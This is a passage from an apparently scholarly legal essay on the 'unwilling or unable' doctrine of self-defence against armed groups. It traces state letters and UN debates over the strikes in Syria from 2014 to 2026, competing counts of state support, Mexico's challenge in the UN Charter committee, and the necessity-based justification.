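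| Syria is unwilling or unable | Canada, 31 March 2015 | Iraq's, with a mention of the threat to Canada |
| Syria is unwilling *and* unable | Turkey, 24 July 2015 | Mainly its own |
| Syria is unwilling or unable | Australia, 9 September 2015 | Iraq's |
| Syria has lost control of the area | Germany, 10 December 2015 | Iraq's and other states' |
| Syria has lost control of the area | Belgium, 7 June 2016 | That of the states ISIS had attacked |
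| No reason that concerns Syria | United Kingdom, 25 November 2014, 7 September and 3 December 2015 | Iraq's; from September 2015 also its own |
| No reason that concerns Syria | France, 8 September 2015 | Not specified |
| No reason that concerns Syria | Norway, 3 June 2016 | Collective, at Iraq's request |

Canada's *Letter dated 31 March 2015 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (Grant, 2015) repeated the American rule almost word for word but did not say that Syria was unwilling or unable. Australia's *Letter dated 9 September 2015 from the Permanent Representative of Australia* (Bird, 2015) did, arguing that Syria had shown this "by its failure to constrain attacks upon Iraqi territory". On that reasoning, the failure is proof enough, however hard the government tried. Corten objects that this would turn a duty to take reasonable measures against armed groups into a duty to succeed.

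Turkey had the most direct claim to be a victim state, so unlike Canada and Australia, it did not need to rely on Iraq's request. In *Letter dated 24 July 2015 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (United Nations, 2015), Turkey reported that attacks from Syria had killed 158 of its citizens since the conflict began. On 20 July, a bombing in the border town of Suruç had killed 32 people, and on 23 July, ISIS had killed a Turkish soldier at a border post. Turkey described the Syrian government as "neither capable of nor willing to" prevent such threats.

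Canada and Australia both doubted the legal case before they adopted it. In September 2014 Australia's prime minister, Tony Abbott, said that the "legalities" of operating in Syria were quite different from those in Iraq. The next month, two weeks after the American letter, Canada's foreign minister told parliament that Canada had no legal basis for acting in Syria. Corten suspects that both governments later changed their minds for political reasons. That may be unfair, since governments can receive better legal advice, but neither pointed to a change in Syria that would have supplied the missing basis. Corten also found that, until 30 September 2015, none of the states that had used the phrase in a letter invoked self-defence in the Security Council's debates on the crisis.

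In a letter quoted by Urs (2017) in *Effective Territorial Control by Non-State Armed Groups and the Right of Self-Defence*, Germany argued that ISIS had occupied part of Syria over which the government "does not at this time exercise effective control". Germany concluded that states ISIS attacked from there could defend themselves, even without Syria's consent. Belgium's ambassador, Frankinet (2016), used nearly the same words in *Letter dated 7 June 2016 from the Permanent Representative of Belgium* and called the situation "exceptional", but left out the remark about consent.

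Corten counts the German letter as an implicit use of the unwilling-or-unable test, and Egan's clearest example of an unable state is one whose government has lost control of an area. But the German argument is narrower than the test. Germany did not accuse Syria of unwillingness in the letter, and its argument would not justify strikes on a group hiding in a city the government still holds. The argument also no longer applies once the group loses its territory, as ISIS did in Syria in March 2019.

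Urs rejects the German argument and doubts that loss of control is any more objective than the unwilling-or-unable test. But outsiders can usually see who governs a town more easily than they can judge a government's intentions. Urs's stronger objection is that a state remains sovereign over land it has lost to rebels, so foreign bombing there is still a use of force against that state, even if the foreign government says it is aiming only at the rebels.

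Britain, France and Norway made no argument about the Syrian government. Rycroft (2015), in *Letter dated 7 September 2015 from the Permanent Representative*, reported a British air strike on a vehicle carrying someone Britain accused of planning imminent attacks on the UK. He added that ISIS was engaged in an armed attack on Iraq and that "therefore" action against it in Syria was lawful. This addresses Egan's question about whom a state may fight, but not the question of where. Delattre (2015), in *Identical letters dated 8 September 2015 from the Permanent Representative of France*, cited only Article 51, Iraq's request for help and the threat to France. For Norway, Pedersen (2016), in *Letter dated 3 June 2016 from the Permanent Representative of Norway*, relied on Iraq's request and a Security Council resolution of November 2015.

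These letters could imply support for the doctrine, but they could equally imply the more permissive claim that a state may strike an armed group abroad whatever the local government is doing. Sendut, in *The Unwilling and Unable Doctrine and Syria*, counts Britain as a supporter because of a statement Prime Minister David Cameron made to parliament in November 2015, but Britain did not include the test in its letters to the UN.

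The Arab states that joined the bombing sent no Article 51 letters. Deeks presumed at the time that they relied on the same theory as the United States. In *Do Attacks on ISIS in Syria Justify the “Unwilling or Unable” Test?* on Opinio Juris, Heller thought it much more likely that they relied on consent from Syria, which had not objected to the strikes.

### A year of silence, then protests

When Heller wrote in December 2014, Syria's position was puzzling. Assad's government had warned in August that uncoordinated strikes would be aggression. Once the strikes began, it complained to the UN about foreign support for the rebels, economic sanctions, and Israeli and Turkish incursions, but for almost a year it did not formally protest the American campaign.

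Syria may have quietly accepted the strikes, since it knew about them in advance and they were hitting its enemy. If so, the United States had Syria's consent during the campaign's first year, whatever it called the strikes, and did not need the doctrine. But Syria's silence is weak evidence of consent, because its government had just said that it required coordination. It may have stayed silent because it saw no advantage in confronting the United States.

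Syria's first protest was against Turkey. In July 2015 it replied to the Turkish letter in a document circulated by the United Nations (2015), accusing Turkey of supporting terrorism. It added that Article 51 entitled Syria to defend itself against terrorists crossing its borders. Syria evidently thought that self-defence could apply to attacks by forces other than regular armies, although it was accusing another state of supporting these fighters.

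In a letter dated 16 September 2015, as Russia prepared to enter the war on Assad's side, Syria accused coalition members Britain, the United States, France, Australia and Belgium of "sophistry" (United Nations, 2015). The next day's protest, *Cartas idénticas de fecha 17 de septiembre de 2015* (United Nations, 2015), answered the British, French and Australian letters in more detail. Syria said it had not requested military action on its territory. It dismissed Australia's claims as false and not worth answering, on the grounds that its army had been fighting ISIS and other groups for four years. It argued that the American-led coalition had achieved nothing tangible and had let ISIS spread, and that any state entering Syrian territory, airspace or waters without consent would violate Syria's sovereignty.

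Syria developed the legal argument in *Identical letters dated 29 December 2015 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2016), a reply to Britain. Syria said that Article 51 requires an ongoing act of aggression by an armed force, a temporary response and respect for the Security Council's authority. It also said that Britain and its allies could not intervene in Syria at the request of a different government, meaning Iraq's. Syria repeated that it would cooperate with any bilateral or multilateral effort against terrorism, and offered its arrangement with Russia as the starting point.

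Iraq's request mattered only because collective self-defence requires a victim that wants help. Iraq could not waive Syria's rights, but that did not settle whether the defence of Iraq could extend into Syria. Syria asserted that coordination was necessary but did not explain what Iraq should do if coordination failed to stop the attacks.

Russia's legal position did not change during the war. Corten quotes it as saying in September 2014 that strikes against ISIS in Syria needed UN approval and the "unequivocal permission" of the government in Damascus. Russia had that permission when it began its own air campaign on 30 September 2015. However, its position is hard to reconcile with its own bombing of Georgia's Pankisi Gorge in 2002.

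### Resolution 2249

On 13 November 2015, two weeks after a bomb destroyed a Russian airliner over Sinai, ISIS attackers killed 130 people in Paris. Both France and Russia now had victims, and on 20 November the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2249. *Security Council ‘Unequivocally’ Condemns ISIL Terrorist Attacks* (United Nations, 2015) gives the full text and summarises the debate.

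The Council described ISIS as a "global and unprecedented threat to international peace and security". In paragraph 5 it called on states with the capacity to do so to take "all necessary measures" on the territory ISIS controlled in Syria and Iraq, and to eradicate the safe haven there. Diplomats normally use "all necessary measures" to authorise force, so the paragraph at first appears to authorise bombing.

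It was not an authorisation, for three reasons that appear in the text:

- The Council "calls upon" states to act. When it authorises force, it normally says that it "authorizes" or "decides".
- It did not invoke Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the part that contains its power to use force.
- It asked for measures "in compliance with international law, in particular with the United Nations Charter". A state therefore still needed a separate legal ground, such as Syria's consent or self-defence.

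The Council also did not endorse the self-defence argument. The resolution mentioned neither Article 51 nor self-defence, although the Council had referred to self-defence in its resolutions after 11 September 2001. Corten considers the omission significant. In the debate, France nevertheless said that collective action could now rest on Article 51, and the United States repeated that Syria could not and would not suppress the threat to Iraq. Russia stressed that France had accepted Russian amendments and that the text now referred to the Charter as the basis for fighting terrorism. All three could vote for the resolution because it left the legal question open.

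The resolution still helped the coalition politically. Fourteen months after the air strikes began, the Council urged states to act on Syrian soil and did not criticise the strikes. It also noted Iraq's letters about the safe haven. Britain soon cited the resolution alongside Article 51, as Security Council Report's *S/2015/928* (2015) records, and Germany, Norway and Belgium followed. In its December letter, Syria asked sarcastically whether a country that had held a permanent seat for seven decades could be unaware of the resolution's limits. Urs agrees with Syria that states were wrong to rely on the resolution, and its wording supports that view.

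### Was Syria unwilling or unable?

Syria was unable to stop ISIS by itself. The group controlled a large part of the country in 2014, and in May 2015 it took the city of Palmyra from government forces. Ban, Germany and Belgium recognised that the government had lost control of the relevant areas.

The case that Syria was unwilling to act is much weaker. Corten considers it undisputed that the Syrian army was fighting ISIS and asking other states for help, which distinguishes Syria from the Taliban's Afghanistan. France alleged a "tactical alliance" between Assad and ISIS but, according to Corten, gave no further explanation or proof. Many Western officials thought that Assad concentrated on the other rebels. That would be evidence of misplaced priorities, but far from enough to show that he wanted ISIS to keep attacking Iraq.

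Deeks's factors also cover what the victim state did to find out whether the territorial state was willing and able to act. The United States did not seek Syria's consent or ask it to act against particular bases. Syria had publicly offered joint action four weeks before the strikes, and the United States did not explain to the Security Council why the offer was inadequate. Under Franklin Berman's 2005 reasoning, a government that offers to act jointly with the victim state is willing.

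There were serious reasons to refuse. Joint operations would have meant sharing intelligence with a government that had used its army against its own people, and perhaps helping it win the civil war. None of the tests lawyers had proposed by 2012 clearly explains whether a victim state may reject a partner for such reasons and then call it unable. If so, whether a state counts as able depends partly on whether the victim state is prepared to work with it.

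Syria's weakness also had foreign causes. The United States, Turkey and several Arab governments supported rebels against Assad while bombing ISIS on his territory. ISIS would probably have been too strong for the Syrian army anyway, but it is uncomfortable for a state to weaken a government and then cite that weakness to justify using force in its country. Deeks's factors do not address this either.

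### From ISIS to Iran-backed militias

By 2019 the coalition and its local partners had taken back all the territory that ISIS held, but American troops stayed in eastern Syria and in Iraq, where militias supported by Iran attacked them. According to the White House's *A Letter to the Speaker of the House and President Pro Tempore* (2021), an attack in Erbil, in northern Iraq, on 15 February 2021 killed a Filipino contractor and wounded an American service member and four American contractors. Ten days later the United States bombed militia facilities in eastern Syria.

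In its report to the Security Council (United Nations, 2021), the United States cited its letter of September 2014. It repeated that states must be able to defend themselves when a government is unwilling or unable to prevent the use of its territory for attacks, but it referred to "non-State militia groups" instead of ISIS.

The 2021 claim used the same words as the 2014 claim but relied on different facts. In 2014 the United States was mainly defending Iraq, at Iraq's request, against a group that was also at war with Syria. In 2021 it was defending its own personnel against militias allied with Assad. Syria could now plausibly be called unwilling, since Assad had little reason to expel fighters who had helped him survive. Germany's argument about lost territory would not have fitted these militias well, and Resolution 2249 did not name them.

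In June 2021 the United States struck two sites in Syria and one in Iraq. It relied on its earlier explanations, including the one from February, in *Letter dated 29 June 2021 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2021). The government of Iraq, the original victim state, condemned the strikes as a violation of Iraqi sovereignty.

The claim widened again in August 2022. According to the White House's *Letter to the Speaker of the House and President Pro Tempore* (2022), militias had attacked two American bases in Syria, the al-Tanf garrison and Green Village. On 23 August the United States bombed a facility that the militias used, and its *Letter dated 26 August 2022 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2022) reported the strike as a response to "armed attacks against the United States". In its *Letter dated 7 September 2022 to the President of the SC* (2022),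 Iran's UN mission "categorically rejected" the accusation that Iran supported the militias.

An attack on a state's troops abroad can be an armed attack on that state. But the US troops were in Syria without its government's consent, and the legal case for their presence rested on the campaign against ISIS. If that case was sound, the United States could argue that it was protecting a lawful deployment. If Syria was right that the deployment was unlawful, the United States was justifying more force in Syria by citing attacks on troops who should not have been there.

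The exchange of attacks grew after the war in Gaza began in October 2023. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, near the Syrian border. Five days later, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024, and most of the Iran-backed militias left Syria as his government collapsed. The same day, the United States bombed more than 75 ISIS targets in central Syria. For a short time, Syria hardly had a government that could consent to such strikes or be unwilling to act against ISIS itself.

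Ahmed al-Sharaa, who led the rebels, became interim president in January 2025. He had once commanded the al-Nusra Front, the al-Qaeda affiliate that the Council had named alongside ISIS in Resolution 2249. His government also fought ISIS, and in November 2025 it joined the international coalition against the group. Syria's information minister said the agreement was political and had no military component so far. Joining therefore did not in itself give other members permission to bomb in Syria.

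The evidence that Syria consented is stronger for the later strikes. On 13 December 2025 a gunman killed two American soldiers and an interpreter near Palmyra. Six days later American and Jordanian aircraft struck dozens of ISIS targets. President Donald Trump said that the Syrian government fully supported the strikes, and Syria's foreign ministry invited the coalition to support the government's efforts against ISIS. British and French aircraft bombed an underground ISIS site near Palmyra on 3 January 2026.

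The new Syrian authorities objected to the hundreds of strikes Israel carried out in Syria after Assad's fall, but many of those strikes targeted the old Syrian army's weapons rather than an armed group.

The legal basis for the December strikes depends on when Syria consented. If it agreed beforehand, its consent made the strikes lawful, and the United States did not need to show that Syria was unwilling or unable to act. If Syria approved only afterwards, it gave up its right to complain, but the United States would still need another justification for the strikes at the time it carried them out. The public statements make prior agreement likely but do not prove it. They also leave the United States free to return to its 2014 argument if a government in Damascus withdraws its cooperation.

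## Whether states have accepted the doctrine as law, 2014 to 2026

The air campaign in Syria gave lawyers more evidence of states' views than all the earlier raids combined. Several governments told the Security Council why they were bombing Syria without its invitation, and others objected. In December 2014, less than three months after the first strikes, Deeks wrote on Lawfare that the test was "starting to seem less controversial and better settled as doctrine". Heller quoted the remark on Opinio Juris and disagreed, and lawyers have argued about how to interpret the evidence ever since.

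A rule can become customary law without every state expressly supporting it. In the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice looked for practice that was extensive and virtually uniform, and that included the states whose interests were specially affected. For this doctrine, the specially affected states should be those that foreign aircraft might bomb as well as those that suffer attacks from abroad. Almost all claims of a right to strike come from states that suffer attacks.

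### How many states support the test?

The most generous count is a survey from October 2016. Elena Chachko and Deeks, in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, wrote that "a growing number of States" believed such force might be lawful. According to Brunnée and Toope, they sorted 26 states as follows:

- Ten explicitly endorsed the test: Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.
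- Three endorsed it implicitly: Belgium, Iran and South Africa.
- Nine had taken ambiguous positions.
- Four objected: Cuba, Ecuador, Syria and Venezuela.

Chachko and Deeks counted what officials said at home as well as what they wrote to the UN, so they listed Britain as a supporter on the basis of David Cameron's public statements alone. That is defensible, since a prime minister's statement to parliament is official. But they also counted Russia and Iran as supporters, though both had condemned the American strikes in Syria, the largest use of the doctrine so far. A government that uses an argument for its own operations but rejects it when a rival uses it has not clearly accepted a rule that binds everyone.

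Heller had been much stricter in *The Absence of Practice Supporting the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (Opinio Juris, 2015), a reply to the German international lawyer Claus Kress, who had called state practice "remarkably consistent" and cited Deeks's 2012 article as proof. Heller found that the article cited only two states as officially endorsing the test, the United States and Britain. His count is too low because it omits Israel and Turkey, which had both made the claim at the UN by 1996.

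He was better justified in refusing to count the Arab states that had joined the bombing, since a state's willingness to use force against an armed group does not reveal its legal reasons. One commenter under his post replied that when an act would otherwise breach a treaty, the state can be presumed to consider it lawful. That is a fair reason to think those states had some legal theory, but the theory could have been Syria's tacit consent, or a right of self-defence that does not depend on what Syria was willing or able to do.

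Corten looked only at what states said inside the UN. He found that four of the fifteen states bombing Syria explicitly invoked the test (the United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey) and that one, Germany, did so implicitly. The Netherlands defended the strikes at home as self-defence but did not raise the argument at the UN. An advantage of this method is that other governments could hear the claims and answer them. But it leaves out anything a government told only its own parliament, so it probably understates support.

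Brunnée and Toope then went through the survey state by state. They removed Germany and Belgium from the list of supporters because both had relied on Syria's loss of territorial control and on a Security Council resolution confirming it. The Czech Republic had been unsure whether the test was part of the customary rule on necessity. Canada had ended its air strikes under a new prime minister, Justin Trudeau, though Brunnée and Toope accept that this was largely a political decision and may not reflect a change of legal opinion. That left four unequivocal supporters (the United States, Israel, Australia and Turkey) and Britain as an ambiguous fifth.

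| Who counted | What they counted | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Heller, February 2015 | Official endorsements cited in Deeks's article | 2 |
| Corten, 2016 | Statements at the UN by the fifteen states bombing Syria | 4, plus Germany implicitly |
| Chachko and Deeks, October 2016 | Official statements, including those made at home | 10, plus 3 implicitly |
| Brunnée and Toope, to May 2017 | Clear endorsements of the test itself, not of narrower ones | 4, plus Britain ambiguously |

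The published counts are based on largely the same letters and speeches, and they differ mainly in how explicit a government must be to count as accepting the doctrine. The highest total is thirteen of the UN's 193 members.

Brunnée and Toope overstate some of their arguments. They read the letters as making a policy argument because the letters say that states "must" be able to defend themselves, rather than that they "can". One verb is weak evidence for that reading, and the American sentence goes on to invoke the inherent right of self-defence under Article 51, which is plainly a legal claim. They also write that no state from Africa, Latin America or central or east Asia had engaged in the debate except through the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mainly developing countries. But the survey they were correcting lists three Latin American objectors, and Corten found that Argentina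 had also criticised the American offensive.

Claims of support for the doctrine have spread through citations by governments and academics. In a January 2017 speech, Britain's attorney general said that "a number of" states had confirmed their acceptance of the test, and cited the Chachko and Deeks survey, which counted Britain among those states. A month earlier the US government had cited three letters to the Security Council as evidence of state practice, but attributed one of them to France when Canada had sent it. Heller's *The Seemingly Inexorable March of “Unwilling or Unable” Through the Academy* (Opinio Juris, 2015) describes an article whose footnote in support of the test cited only Deeks's essay.

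Opponents have also tried to show that many scholars are on their side. In mid-2016 more than 200 international lawyers signed a "plea against the abusive invocation of self-defence as a response to terrorism", which Corten's research centre in Brussels had launched. They argued that a state's inability to end terrorism on its territory, despite its efforts, does not entitle others to bomb it without its consent, and they warned that governments could use such a rule against a great many countries. They did not oppose all force against terrorist groups. The plea makes it hard to claim a scholarly consensus for the doctrine, but it is no better as evidence of custom than the articles on the other side, because custom comes from states. Scholars who have studied the same material also disagree. Christian Marxsen and Anne Peters, who edited a 2019 book also called *Self-Defence against Non-State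 Actors*, report that its three contributors each reached a different answer.

### What blocs of states have said

A survey of individual governments omits their joint statements. In September 2016 the Non-Aligned Movement declared that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". Brunnée and Toope give this declaration considerable weight, and it would settle the matter if the only test were the number of states on each side.

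The declaration is limited evidence against the doctrine, for two reasons. It does not mention the test, and supporters of the doctrine deny that they are rewriting Article 51. Some members of the movement have also acted differently on their own. Bahrain, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates took part in or supported the strikes on ISIS, and Azerbaijan, which chaired the movement in 2021, argued that year for a broad right to use force against armed groups abroad. Still, the declaration ties its reading of Article 51 to the judgments of the International Court, which lean against the doctrine.

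The Arab League, with 22 members, has come closer to rejecting a specific claim. Heller relies on its condemnation of Israel's attacks on Hezbollah in Lebanon, but another commenter under his post pointed out that the League may have been objecting to disproportionate force. Corten gives a better example. On 18 December 2015 Turkey told the Security Council that it had a right to defend itself against ISIS and the PKK in areas "beyond the reach of the Iraqi Government". Six days later the League condemned Turkey's incursion into Iraq as a violation of Iraqi sovereignty and demanded an immediate withdrawal. The League therefore knew which legal argument it was rejecting. But Corten admits that the League's legal reasons are hard to determine, and some of its members were bombing Syria without an invitation at the time.

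In October 2018 the 33-member Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC) noted "with concern" in the General Assembly's legal committee that more and more states were sending Article 51 letters about counter-terrorism operations, usually after the event. It called any force that breaches the Charter illegal and unjustifiable, and asked for an open debate. Mexico (2025) quotes the statement in a position paper on Article 51. The statement is more relevant to the doctrine than the Non-Aligned declaration, but CELAC did not say whether an armed group can commit an armed attack, and it did not reject the unwilling-or-unable test by name.

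The African Union's 2024 common position goes further than either by requiring attribution to a state. The Union has 55 members, so it is hard to claim that the doctrine has general support unless individual African governments turn out to disagree with the common position.

### The meeting of 24 February 2021

Mexico joined the Security Council as an elected member in 2021 and called an Arria-formula meeting to ask governments for their views. A Council member can open this kind of informal session to other states. According to Mexico's *Chair's summary of the Arria-formula meeting of the Security Council* (2021), 33 other states spoke, 13 of them Council members. They met by video for three hours, and each delegation had three minutes to speak.

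The legal scholar Adil Haque, writing in Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021), saw an advantage in the format. States could discuss the law in the abstract, without having to judge a politically charged strike on incomplete evidence. He sorted the statements, and with Mexico included they fall into these groups:

| Position | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive: no force without the territorial state's consent | Brazil, China, Mexico, Sri Lanka | 4 |
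| Intermediate: force only where state authority is completely absent | Austria | 1 |
| Expansive: a broad right of self-defence against armed groups abroad | Australia, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Netherlands, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States | 9 |
| Ambiguous | France, India, Norway, Pakistan, Qatar, Russia, St Vincent and the Grenadines | 7 |
| Did not address the question | Armenia, Finland, Georgia, Iran, Ireland, Kenya, Liechtenstein, Ukraine | 8 |
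| Position impossible to infer reliably | Ecuador, Peru, Syria, Tunisia, Vietnam | 5 |

The nine outnumber the four by more than two to one, but the sample was self-selected, because only states with an interest in the subject and a free slot took part. Germany, Canada and Israel, which the 2016 survey lists as supporters, did not speak, and neither did Cuba or Venezuela, which it lists as objectors. Adding Azerbaijan, Denmark and Estonia to the survey's thirteen supporters brings the total to sixteen, which is less than a tenth of the UN's membership.

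The nine expansive states also did not all endorse the same rule. Australia and the Netherlands used the words "unwilling or unable" as a condition for using force. Belgium, which had stressed Syria's loss of control in 2016, now said only that states may defend themselves against armed groups on another state's territory. It did not say what the victim state must first find out about the territorial state.

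The widest gap was between the United States and everyone else in the group:

- *Imminence.* Australia, Estonia, the Netherlands and Britain require an attack that is under way or imminent. The United States did not mention imminence. Since 2016 it has held that after a first lawful strike against a group, it need not show that another attack is imminent before each later strike, as long as hostilities continue.
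- *Where the attack comes from.* Australia and the Netherlands would allow force where the attacks originate from the territorial state. The United States bombed Iraqi militias in Syria the day after the meeting, and its letter to the Council complained that they were using Syrian territory, without alleging that any attack had come from there.
- *Gravity.* The Netherlands requires force of a certain scale and effects, beyond isolated incidents. In the American view any illegal use of force is an armed attack.
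- *When the right ends.* The Netherlands would apply the same criteria to the end of an armed attack as to its beginning, with some leeway for a state that cannot tell whether the attack is over or has only paused. Haque reads the American position as allowing force for as long as the United States expects further attacks, even distant ones.

Haque concludes that the United States seems alone in claiming a right to strike across a border when no actual or imminent attack comes from the other side. So Dutch or Australian support for the doctrine does not extend to the American version.

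Three of the ambiguous statements came from large military powers. In 2019 France still insisted that an armed attack be attributable to a state, with an exception for a "quasi-State" like ISIS. In 2021 it said that Article 51 does not define who the aggressor must be, and did not mention the exception. Haque suspects that France did not mean to change its position.

Russia said that Article 51 was not written for armed groups, but that its language allows a broader reading, which became practical after 11 September 2001. If a government is using all available means against terrorists and is open to cooperation, Russia thinks other states must ask for that government's cooperation and consent, even if relations are bad. Asking for these is almost exactly what the United States had declined to do in Syria. Russia did not say what follows if such a government refuses without a good reason.

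India listed three conditions: the group has repeatedly carried out armed attacks, the host state is unwilling to deal with it, and the host state actively supports and sponsors the attack. Haque thinks that India probably meant all three to apply together. If so, its position covers states that sponsor attacks, as India accuses Pakistan of doing, but not states that are merely unable to deal with the group. India also attributed the rule to "a growing number of States", in a sentence worded much like the opening of Chachko and Deeks's survey. The survey, which Britain had already cited as evidence of state opinion, seems to have influenced India's statement.

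### Mexico's paper and the UN Charter committee

Mexico had also been looking for a permanent forum, because an informal meeting produces no decision. It chose the General Assembly's Special Committee on the Charter, which is open to all UN members and reviews proposals about how the UN works. Mexico submitted a working paper on Articles 2(4) and 51 in February 2020, and from 2022 it asked the committee every year to put the subject on its agenda.

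The committee works by consensus, so a few members can block a proposal. In its 2025 paper, Mexico says that a minority of states, all of which had invoked the doctrine, kept the item off the agenda while support for the item grew. Mexico does not name these states. The dispute also prevented the committee from adopting a complete report for three years in a row. In a statement to the General Assembly's legal committee, Mexico called this inadmissible because the report is technical and factual.

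With the committee stuck, Mexico sent the position paper to the Secretary-General and the Security Council on 10 January 2025. In it, Mexico counts at least thirteen states that have reported military action going beyond Article 51 since 2014, and at least 78 invocations of the article since 2021. Mexico does not say how many of the 78 relied on the doctrine, so the figure is not a count of claims under it.

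Mexico's legal argument has these parts:

1. Article 51 covers armed attacks by one state on another. An armed group's acts count only if they are attributable to a state.
2. The doctrine contains no test for attribution. It asks whether a government is "unwilling" or "unable", which is vague and open to arbitrary use, above all against postcolonial and other vulnerable states.
3. Practice can change how states read Article 51 only if it reflects the agreement of the parties to the Charter. The letters differ too much in tone and reasoning to show any agreement.
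4. The practice is neither general nor accepted as law, so the doctrine is not custom either.

The third point is the most persuasive, and the differences between the Syria letters support it. The first is more contested than Mexico acknowledges. Mexico says the judges reiterated in the 2005 Congo judgment that a state may not use force against armed groups on another state's territory without that state's consent or the Council's authorisation. But the judges left open whether self-defence could justify such force.

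The committee has made a little progress since then. Its report on the February 2025 session (United Nations, 2025) was the first substantive one after the three failures, and Brazil had joined Mexico as a sponsor of the proposal. A draft chapter from the same session (United Nations, 2025) records the disagreement in diplomatic language. Some delegations urged flexibility about new subjects, while others wanted subjects that were practical, non-political, not duplicated elsewhere in the UN, and likely to win consensus. The last condition lets opponents of a proposal create their own grounds for rejecting it, because they can deny it consensus.

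Mexico raised its proposal again in February 2026. The session's document list (United Nations, 2026) still places it under "identification of new subjects", and the catalogue entry for the committee's report (United Nations, 2026) shows that the report annexes the revised Mexican and Brazilian paper. After more than six years, the committee is still considering whether to take up the subject. Meanwhile, states have continued to send Article 51 letters about groups including Hezbollah and the Houthis.

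### Does silence count as acceptance?

Most states have never individually said what they think of the doctrine. Its supporters have a large majority if that silence counts as agreement, and somewhere between two and sixteen states if it does not.

In 2018 the International Law Commission concluded that a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. According to the commission's commentary, the state must have had the time and ability to respond, and it must have known of the practice or the practice must have been public enough to presume that it knew.

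Silence can hurt a state's legal position. In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case, which Mexico cites, Thailand lost a temple to Cambodia in 1962 partly because it had not objected to a map it received decades earlier that put the temple on the Cambodian side.

There is a reasonable case that the Commission's conditions have been met for the strikes on ISIS. Every government knew that the United States was bombing Syria, and a foreign air attack on a UN member without its consent is about as strong a reason to react as international law offers. States have also shown that they can react. Corten notes that they debated the legal arguments at the UN over Yugoslavia in 1999, Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011. The campaign in Syria went on for years, but only a few states called it illegal.

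Mexico answers that most governments were in no position to respond. Article 51 letters are formally public, but the UN does not circulate them to all members, and finding one in its document system requires specific information. Small missions lack the staff to search. The Council often does not discuss the letters either. Mexico counts ten that it failed to discuss in 2020, seven in 2021, one in 2022 and four in 2023. Unlike Thailand, which had the map, a small country may never learn that a letter exists.

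This reasoning is convincing for a letter about a minor strike, but much less so for Syria, where newspapers and legal blogs reported the American argument within days. It has also weakened over time, because foreign ministries cannot easily claim never to have heard of the doctrine since Mexico had its paper circulated as a General Assembly document in January 2025.

Corten has a better explanation for the silence over Syria. The coalition hardly mentioned self-defence in the Council's debates and Syria was slow to protest, so other governments had little reason to give an opinion. Many were also glad that ISIS was being fought, and protesting to Washington has diplomatic consequences. A government can stay silent for any of these reasons while thinking the legal argument is wrong.

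The American, German and French letters implied three different rules. A state that stayed silent after all three cannot have accepted all of them, and its silence does not show which one it prefers. This problem would remain even if every government had received every letter.

States have also tried to settle the matter by saying what their silence means. Mexico's summary of the 2021 meeting records that most participants did not think silence should count as acquiescence in claims of self-defence. That view gives some reason for caution to anyone who later relies on silence, but it came from a few dozen states and cannot be attributed to those that did not attend.

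Haque, who thinks the restrictive reading is correct, argues that the division of opinion leaves the law as it was in 1945. This puts the burden of proof on those who claim that the law has changed, which seems right for an exception to the ban on force. It does not mean that the silent states oppose the doctrine. Nor does their silence show assent, since they would then also have assented to Mexico's paper, which rejects the doctrine outright.

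## How lawyers have tried to justify force on the territory of a state that did not attack, 2007 to 2025

The nine states that claimed a broad right of self-defence at the 2021 meeting all assumed that an armed group can commit an armed attack. Even if they are right, the victim state gains a right only against the group, and it must still justify breaching the sovereignty of the state where it strikes. Blum and Goldberg (2022), in *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine*, liken such a strike to sending troops into a neutral country during an ordinary war, because the territorial state has attacked nobody.

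The legal scholar Derek Jinks complains that lawyers have argued about the doctrine's formal basis with almost no sustained thought about what the rule is for. They have offered five main justifications since 2007. The hardest case for all of them is a weak government that has done nothing wrong, so it helps to have one in mind:

An armed group is shelling towns in state A from a border valley in state B. B, a poor state, sends its only well-equipped brigade into the valley, but the group defeats it. A then offers to send aircraft, but B's government refuses because it fears that inviting foreign bombers would cause its collapse. A bombs the group's camp anyway. The bombs also destroy a bridge and kill three villagers.

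### Necessity within self-defence

The most common justification treats the test as part of necessity, one of the ordinary conditions of self-defence. Kimberley Trapp argued along these lines in a 2007 article, *Back to Basics*. Deeks places the test there too, as does the International Law Association. The argument goes like this:

1. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence against an armed attack, whoever commits it.
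2. The right covers only necessary force.
3. If B will stop the group itself, A does not need to use force.
4. If B will not or cannot stop it, and nothing else would work, A does need to, and it must act where the group is.
5. A may therefore use force in B, but only against the group.

The last step also lets Trapp answer the International Court's rulings on attribution. Suraj Bhaskaran sets out Trapp's reading of them in a 2021 article, also called *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*. Trapp argues that in the Nicaragua and Congo cases the Court was judging force against the territorial state itself. Uganda, for instance, had fought the Congo instead of confining itself to the areas where the rebels were. Attribution would then be required for attacking B, but not for attacking a group inside B. This is a fair reading of the Congo judgment, which left open the question of force against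 a group. It fits less well with the Wall opinion, in which the Court described self-defence as a response to an attack by another state.

Bhaskaran wants to use necessity to restrain states by making the test an extra condition that a state claiming self-defence would have to meet reasonably and objectively. But a condition on using a right cannot also be the source of that right. Corten, whom Blum and Goldberg quote, makes this objection about necessity in general, which lawyers treat "not … as opening a right to self-defence, but as restraining its exercise". Someone running from an attacker may have no way out except through a neighbour's house, but that need does not explain why the neighbour would lose the right to keep the door shut.

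Supporters can reply that self-defence would be nearly useless against armed groups if it stopped at the border. Jinks points out that a state invokes self-defence because it wants to act on another state's territory without consent. This is a good reason to want the rule, but it assumes that the attacked state's right to defend itself outranks the territorial state's right to be left alone. Jinks finds such a ranking hard to reconcile with the Charter, because Article 2(4) bans more kinds of force than the armed attacks that trigger Article 51.

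On this first view, A may bomb the camp. The strike is necessary because B was defeated, and B's honest effort affects only how long A should have waited.

### The territorial state's own failure

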